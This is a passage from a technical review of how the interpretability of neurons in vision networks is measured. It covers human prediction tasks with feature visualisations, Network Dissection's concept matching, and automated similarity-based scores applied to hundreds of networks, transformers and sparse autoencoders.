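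A more serious problem is that the reference photographs resemble the right answer, because both came from the same 110 top images. If most of these show dogs on grass, participants can choose the photograph with grass and be right even if the neuron responds only to dogs. Participants who see synthetic images don't get this help. Synthetic images also excite neurons about ten times as strongly as the photographs do, so they may exaggerate the feature. When the researchers stopped the search at the activation of a typical top photograph, the images were low in contrast and showed almost nothing recognisable.

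Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how networks respond to natural images. This is a good defence of photographs as a practical tool, but it is less convincing as an argument about faithfulness, because people can answer correctly by matching backgrounds without understanding what excites the neuron.

The test with covered photographs largely removes this advantage, because both versions come from the same photograph and so resemble the references about equally. In this test the reference photographs lost their lead, as expected if the objection is right. However, the task was so hard that accuracy was nearly the same with every kind of reference, and this difficulty could also have hidden a real difference.

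A better check would still ask people to choose between two different images, but using either images from another source, such as drawings, or photographs with changed backgrounds. If accuracy then fell for people shown reference photographs but not for people shown visualisations, the resemblance between photographs would explain much of the original gap.

### Causes that photographs leave ambiguous

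In the test with covered photographs, people who had visualisations did no better than people who had photographs. The test was meant to check the remaining defence of visualisations, which is that they can reveal a cause that photographs cannot isolate. The result is evidence against that claim for the neurons and images in the experiment.

It is not strong evidence, because the square is large. In many photographs it would hide a dog's eyes and much of its face. Someone who thinks the neuron responds to eyes and someone who thinks it responds to faces would then give the same answer, so the test could not show which of them was right. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that fixed-size squares limit how precisely they can cover the important part of an image.

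The blurred photographs are another reason for caution. They showed participants which patch of each reference image mattered most, which should have been very useful, but participants were no more accurate than with ordinary photographs. Either people could not apply this information to a new image, or the task cannot detect moderate differences in understanding.

To test the claim properly, researchers would need neurons whose top images are consistent with two different causes. They could edit photographs to separate the two, for example by removing the eyes from a dog's face in one version and altering everything except the eyes in another. The neuron's activations on the edited photographs would show which cause matters. If people who had seen visualisations predicted these activations better than people who had seen only photographs, the visualisations would have supplied information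 that the photographs lacked. An average over randomly chosen neurons could miss this benefit, since photographs may already make the cause clear for most of them.

### Tests since 2025

Developers of new visualisation methods have adopted the task with covered photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version for MACO in which people see four visualisations in a grid and then choose between two covered images.

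Görgün and colleagues used the same protocol to compare VITAL with MACO and the older method of Olah and colleagues. Across nine randomly chosen hidden neurons in a ResNet-50, the 42 participants were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the older method. They were also more confident with VITAL.

The differences are small. The exact percentages are consistent with 126 answers for each method, or three from each participant, which would put VITAL eight answers ahead of MACO. The older method's 87 per cent is far above the 67 per cent in the 2021 experiment, probably because the questions were easier, although the different network could have contributed.

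The reported results include no group that saw photographs and none that worked without references, so they cannot show whether VITAL's pictures help more than a neuron's top images, or how many questions people could have answered without help. The comparison with photographs would be particularly informative because VITAL builds its pictures from the activations of a neuron's top image patches. If people did equally well with the patches themselves, the synthetic images would give little extra help with prediction.

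In a separate study, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well visualisations matched image patches that strongly excite a neuron. VITAL received many more high ratings than MACO. These ratings measure resemblance to the patches rather than how well people can predict what excites the neuron, so they favour VITAL.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants can't solve by ruling one image out. Participants either click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to be active or describe the feature in their own words. Clicking tests whether people know where the feature is, not just which photograph contains it. A description can reveal a wrong interpretation that happens to lead to correct choices.

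The participants see a MACO visualisation, nine top images and maps of the important regions together, so the results do not show what the visualisation contributes. Removing it for half of the participants would show its effect. The features also come from sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons, and the researchers designed the tasks mainly to compare networks.

Some recent tests use no synthetic images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked participants, initially 21, to work out what two sparse autoencoder features respond to. For each feature, they saw five top images marked with how strongly different patches activated it. The study used only two features because even those took people 25 minutes on average.

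## Comparisons across many architectures and training sets

Most of the tests with human participants used InceptionV1, so they reveal little about neurons in other networks. To compare networks, researchers need a measure they can apply to all of them in the same way.

### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, checked whether each neuron responds to something that has a name. They assembled Broden, a dataset of images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so Broden records where a lamp is in an image.

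1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union.
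5. If the neuron's highest ratio is above 0.04, count it as a detector of that concept.

For example, if a neuron marks 200 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 300 and they share 50, the ratio is 50/450, or 0.11.

The limit of 0.04 looks low, but the neuron marks very few pixels. If it marks 0.5 per cent of them and the concept covers 5 per cent, even a neuron that never marks anything else gets only 0.1. (This is approximate, because the calculation leaves out images without labels of the relevant type.)

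The low limit also lets in neurons that respond to several things. Suppose a concept covers 2 per cent of the pixels and half of a neuron's marks, or 0.25 per cent of the pixels, fall on it. The ratio is 0.25/2.25, or 0.11, which is above the limit, so a neuron that responds equally to dogs and cars could count as a dog detector. In GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), one detector responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets. The test therefore finds neurons that respond to at least one nameable thing, which is a weaker property than input coherence.

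For AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs, people agreed with 71 per cent of the labels in the last convolutional layer and 37 per cent in the first. They agreed with 91 and 82 per cent, respectively, of the descriptions that other people had written for the same neurons.

### Counting concepts in different networks

Bau and colleagues compared networks by counting how many different concepts the neurons in the last convolutional layer detected. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer follow-up, added DenseNet-161, which ranked between ResNet and VGG.

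The researchers suggest that deeper networks have more interpretable neurons, but the layers also differ in width. The last convolutional layer has 512 neurons in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-152, which gives ResNet many more chances to match a concept. When the follow-up divided the number of concepts by the number of neurons, VGG ranked first. That ratio is biased against wide layers, because they are more likely to have several neurons that detect the same concept, and each concept counts only once.

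An experiment with AlexNet supports the explanation based on width. Widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons produced many more concepts, with almost no change in accuracy, while widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few. But the researchers also removed the fully connected layers, so width was not the only change.

The comparison of datasets is cleaner because the researchers trained the same architectures on both ImageNet and Places. The networks trained on Places detected more concepts. Their explanation is that a scene contains many objects, so recognising a kitchen may require detectors for ovens, sinks and cupboards.

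Using Broden may exaggerate this difference because its vocabulary suits networks trained on Places. Its scene labels and many of its object labels come from ADE, a dataset of scenes. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a neuron that responds to just one breed could get a low ratio for "dog" because it doesn't respond to the others. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss neurons with such narrow responses.

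When an AlexNet trained on ImageNet was trained further on Places, 139 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer kept the same concept label. In the other direction, 135 did. Training on new images therefore changed the label of nearly half the neurons, even though the architecture stayed the same.

The features those neurons detected may have changed less than their labels. Of the 117 neurons with new labels after the move to Places, 47 still responded to similar shapes, 31 to similar textures, 18 to similar colours and 13 to similar types of object. One neuron's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls, but it may have responded to white, streaky textures all along. Visualising the neuron before and after the change could have tested this.

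The training method also affects which detectors form. Three more AlexNets, trained on Places starting from different random weights, had similar numbers of detectors, so chance variation was small. Adding batch normalisation greatly reduced the number, although accuracy was slightly higher. Removing dropout from the fully connected layers produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation and still had the most concepts, so something else in their design, perhaps width, must have outweighed its effect.

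Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to spread a concept over several neurons. To test how much such mixing matters, they used a random rotation to replace the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with mixtures of them. Later layers can reverse a rotation exactly, so the network could still compute the same function, but the individual mixtures matched 80 per cent fewer concepts than the original neurons had. A network's accuracy therefore does not determine whether its individual neurons are interpretable.

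This result is compatible with Klindt and colleagues' finding that k-means directions had more uniform top images than neurons, because random mixtures can be worse than neurons while carefully chosen ones are better.

### People's predictions for nine networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested nine networks with the task used in the InceptionV1 experiments, in which people choose which of two photographs excites a neuron more. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The researchers chose them so that some comparisons would isolate one aspect of design or training.

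| Networks compared | Main difference |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 | Depth, width and connections |
| ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B | Attention or convolution |
| ResNet-50, CLIP ResNet-50 | 1 million ImageNet photographs or 400 million captioned images |
| ViT-B, CLIP ViT-B | The same |
| ResNet-50, robust ResNet-50 | Ordinary training or training to resist adversarial examples |

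The CLIP networks were trained on a larger dataset than ImageNet, and they learned from captions instead of labels. If their neurons had been much easier to interpret, either difference could have been the reason.

The researchers picked 84 neurons at random from each network, and 30 people answered questions about each neuron. When the references were photographs, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and few of the differences between networks were significant. People did somewhat worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study. Neither a larger network nor a larger dataset led to a clear improvement.

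These results do not rule out small differences. The researchers considered a gap of 10 percentage points large enough to matter in practice and chose the number of neurons so that they would be likely to detect it.

Answering by elimination may also affect the ranking. In the control experiment by Colin and colleagues, elimination helped people more with a ResNet-50 than with a vision transformer. If the same was true in the 2023 experiment, part of the transformers' lower score comes from the low references rather than from the images that excite the neurons.

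### Visualisations with settings for each neuron

The 2023 study also compared feature visualisations across networks. The usual settings had been developed for GoogLeNet and did not work well for other networks. The best settings could differ even between two neurons in the same layer, so Zimmermann and colleagues chose them separately for each neuron.

Each search ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradient was no longer shrinking. The researchers looked for the largest weight on the term that rewards differences between images at which the visualisations still activated the neuron at least as strongly as any photograph did. They repeatedly increased the weight tenfold until it was too large, then narrowed it down in six steps. The settings differed between networks, but all the visualisations met the same standard of activation.

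Visualisations helped people less than photographs did for all seven networks tested this way. They helped more for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary ResNet-50 or any other network except GoogLeNet. Both ResNets have the same architecture, so robust training probably explains the improvement. A robust network has fewer directions in which meaningless patterns raise the activation, so the search is less likely to produce static.

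People tended to do worse with visualisations on networks with higher ImageNet accuracy, but there was no such relation with photographs. This suggests that the drop comes from the visualisation method, which works less well on newer networks even with adjusted settings, and not from less coherent neurons.

The researchers then made the questions harder for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations and the corresponding point at the low end, instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were visualisations. This partly answers the objection that extreme test images put visualisations at a disadvantage, because less extreme images did not help visualisations catch up. However, accuracy with visualisations had little room to fall.

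### Replacing people with a program

The 2023 experiment cost about $12,000 and covered 767 neurons. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel proposed using a program instead of human participants. The full version, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, appeared the same year.

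The program answers the same questions by measuring how closely each test photograph resembles the references. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure that combines several pretrained vision networks and was further trained on people's judgements of which images look alike. DreamSim converts each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two images is the cosine between their lists.

Let q₊ be the test photograph that excites the neuron and q₋ the one that does not. Let E₊ be the nine high references and E₋ the nine low ones. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references. The program computes

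Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋),

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋),

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 questions about the neuron, and a score of 0.5 is chance level.

The published value of α is 0.16, which cannot be right if the formula multiplies by it. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ is at most 4 and p would never exceed about 0.65. Yet the study reports scores up to 0.99. The program presumably divides by 0.16 instead, in which case a difference of 0.3 gives p = σ(1.875), or 0.87.

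To see how the score relates to input coherence, suppose two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.6 and two images of different kinds have a similarity of 0.2. The table gives the score for several imaginary neurons.

| High references and q₊ | Low references and q₋ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All one kind | Unrelated images | 0.92 |
| Two equal clusters | Unrelated images | 0.78 |
| Four equal clusters | Unrelated images | 0.65 |
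| Unrelated images | All one kind | 0.92 |

The score falls as the top images divide into more clusters, so it partly measures input coherence. But the last neuron scores as high as the first, even though its top images have nothing in common. The program can answer by elimination, as a person can. It also compares whole photographs, so a shared background can raise the score.

### How well the program agrees with people

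The program's scores for individual neurons had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy in the 2023 data. People gave only about 30 answers per neuron, which the researchers estimated limited the correlation to about 0.82. They used 5 per cent of the neurons to choose α, the only value they fitted.

They then tested the program on neurons that nobody had rated. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to answer questions about them. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring neurons, worse on random neurons and worst on the low-scoring ones. The correlation was 0.85. This result is better evidence than the agreement with old data, although choosing extreme neurons tends to raise a correlation.

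The correlation was 0.98 for averages over whole networks. However, the comparison has 14 conditions for nine networks, and the extra conditions apparently come from the two networks with harder questions. Both people and the program should do worse on those questions, so some of the agreement probably reflects question difficulty rather than differences between architectures.

The program also works with visualisations as references. With the same settings, its average scores then correlated at 0.95 with people's accuracy.

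### Scores for 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs as references to score more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Average scores per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best neurons scored about the same in every network. Most of the differences between networks came from the worst neurons, and some networks had a distinct group of neurons that scored barely above 0.5.

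Among 835 networks, all trained at least partly on ImageNet, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The comparison cannot show whether accuracy itself makes neurons harder to interpret, because the networks also differ in architecture and training data, and the most accurate ones are often larger or were trained on more images.

Network Dissection had found the opposite, that networks with more object detectors had features more useful for classifying images in other datasets. Both results can be true because Network Dissection counted distinct concepts, while the other study averaged over all neurons. For example, if 300 of 2,000 neurons detect different objects in one network and 200 of 500 do in another, the first network has more concepts but a lower share of interpretable neurons (15 per cent compared with 40).

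Some differences between layers appeared across many architectures. Neurons in linear and convolutional layers usually scored slightly higher than those in normalisation layers. Scores began high in early layers, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose until near the end and then dropped again. This pattern is more detailed than the result of the human study, which found no strong relation with depth in most networks. The exceptions were the two CLIP networks, whose later layers were clearly easier to interpret than their early ones. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed this difference much less, so it must come from the training images or the task.

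Wider layers also tended to score higher. This fits the idea that when a network has too few neurons for its features, some neurons respond to several features. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between width and score was 0.94, but the researchers calculated it from the averages of five groups of layers. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual layers, so the correlation across individual layers would be much weaker. Wide layers also tend to be deep in the network, which could explain part of the relationship.

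The clearest evidence that training affects the score comes from a single ResNet-50, which the researchers scored after each of 100 passes through ImageNet. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while its accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise. If so, a lower score does not necessarily mean that a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Two networks with the same design and data could also get different scores just because one trained for longer.

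### Vision transformers

The 2023 study included no visualisations for vision transformers because the researchers could not find a method they trusted. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) had claimed that visualisation works on these models if it targets the right part of the network.

To apply attention, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each patch. It compares the patch's query with the keys of all the patches to determine how much of each patch's value to use. When the 2022 study visualised components of these vectors, the images were uninterpretable and resembled adversarial patterns. Its successful visualisations came from other parts of the network. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs, they followed the 2022 study in testing only the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each patch's vector separately.

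They rejected its visualisation method, however, because one step adds so much noise to the image that they considered the procedure close to a random search for images that activate the neuron. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again. This is a reason to be cautious about what gradients alone can find in a transformer, but it doesn't show that the images are unfaithful. An image found by random search can still contain what activates the neuron, and the top photographs can be used to check whether it does.

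Later methods have also weakened the idea that transformers are hard to visualise, since other networks recognised VITAL's images for one transformer about as well as they recognised photographs. Image quality depends heavily on the visualisation method, so it is a poor basis for comparing transformers with convolutional networks.

Some neurons in the 2022 study responded to abstract themes. One responded to many kinds of scenes connected with music, another to images related to death, and others to visual characteristics associated with adjectives or prepositions. These neurons appeared in transformers trained with language, as CLIP is, so they may result more from the captions than from the architecture. Finding such neurons in a CLIP ResNet but not in a transformer trained on ImageNet labels would support that explanation.

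### The network that judges similarity

The music neuron also shows why the choice of similarity measure matters. A violin, a concert crowd and a page of sheet music look different but share a theme, so a measure based on appearance would put them in separate clusters, while one trained on captions might put them together.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this choice by replacing DreamSim with two older measures. LPIPS uses AlexNet to compare images, and DISTS uses VGG-16.

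| Similarity measure | Correlation with people, networks | Correlation with people, neurons |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |

All three measures agreed closely with human judgements when averaged over each network, but LPIPS was much less reliable for individual neurons. Errors for single neurons can cancel out in these averages, unless a measure consistently favours one kind of feature, such as colour, that is more common in some networks than in others. Agreement between the three measures makes a large bias of this kind less likely, although all three rely on networks trained on photographs.

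Other scores use only the images that excite the neuron, which prevents answering by elimination. For the monosemanticity score, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* uses a large set of images and computes

MS = Σ rₙrₘsₙₘ / Σ rₙrₘ,

where both sums cover all pairs of different images, rₙ is the rescaled activation for image n and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m. Suppose three images have activations of 1, 1 and 0.1, the first two have a similarity of 0.8, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 with each of them. The score is (0.8 + 0.01 + 0.01)/1.2, or 0.68, compared with a plain average of 0.33.

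Sparse autoencoder features did much better than CLIP's neurons on this score, partly because of how it rescales activations. Zimmermann and colleagues used their own score to compare a layer's neurons with the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference. The two studies examined different networks and autoencoders, but their conflicting results suggest that the apparent benefit of autoencoders depends on the score.

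*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) separates two properties. Clarity measures how closely the images that represent a neuron agree in meaning, according to a large pretrained model that turns each image into a vector. For polysemanticity, the method divides the vectors into h clusters, V₁ to V_h, adds up the vectors in each and computes

polysemanticity = 1 − clarity(ΣV₁, …, ΣV_h).

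When there are two clusters and agreement is measured by cosine similarity, a cosine of 0.9 between the clusters' sums gives a polysemanticity of 0.1, and a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.8. A neuron whose images vary but all concern one topic could therefore have low clarity without being very polysemantic. The study also considered measuring polysemanticity by how much clarity increases when the images are split into clusters, but this agreed less well with people's judgements.

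The SemanticLens experiments include ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers. A comparison between architectures is fair only if the same embedding model turns the images into vectors for all of them. Otherwise, a difference in clarity could come from the embedding model. Even when the embedding model is the same, it can give the wrong result for a particular neuron. For example, CLIP would class the triangle-detecting neuron as polysemantic.

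The model used to judge similarity also has to suit the data. Besides ImageNet, the study used ISIC 2019, a skin-lesion dataset, and its models included WhyLesionCLIP, which specialises in such images. A general model might rate most lesions as similar, which would give almost every neuron high clarity. The same could happen with MNIST, whose images all show pale digits on a dark background. Scores for networks trained on digits and on photographs would then differ even if their neurons were equally coherent. A researcher could correct for this by subtracting the average similarity of random images from the same dataset.
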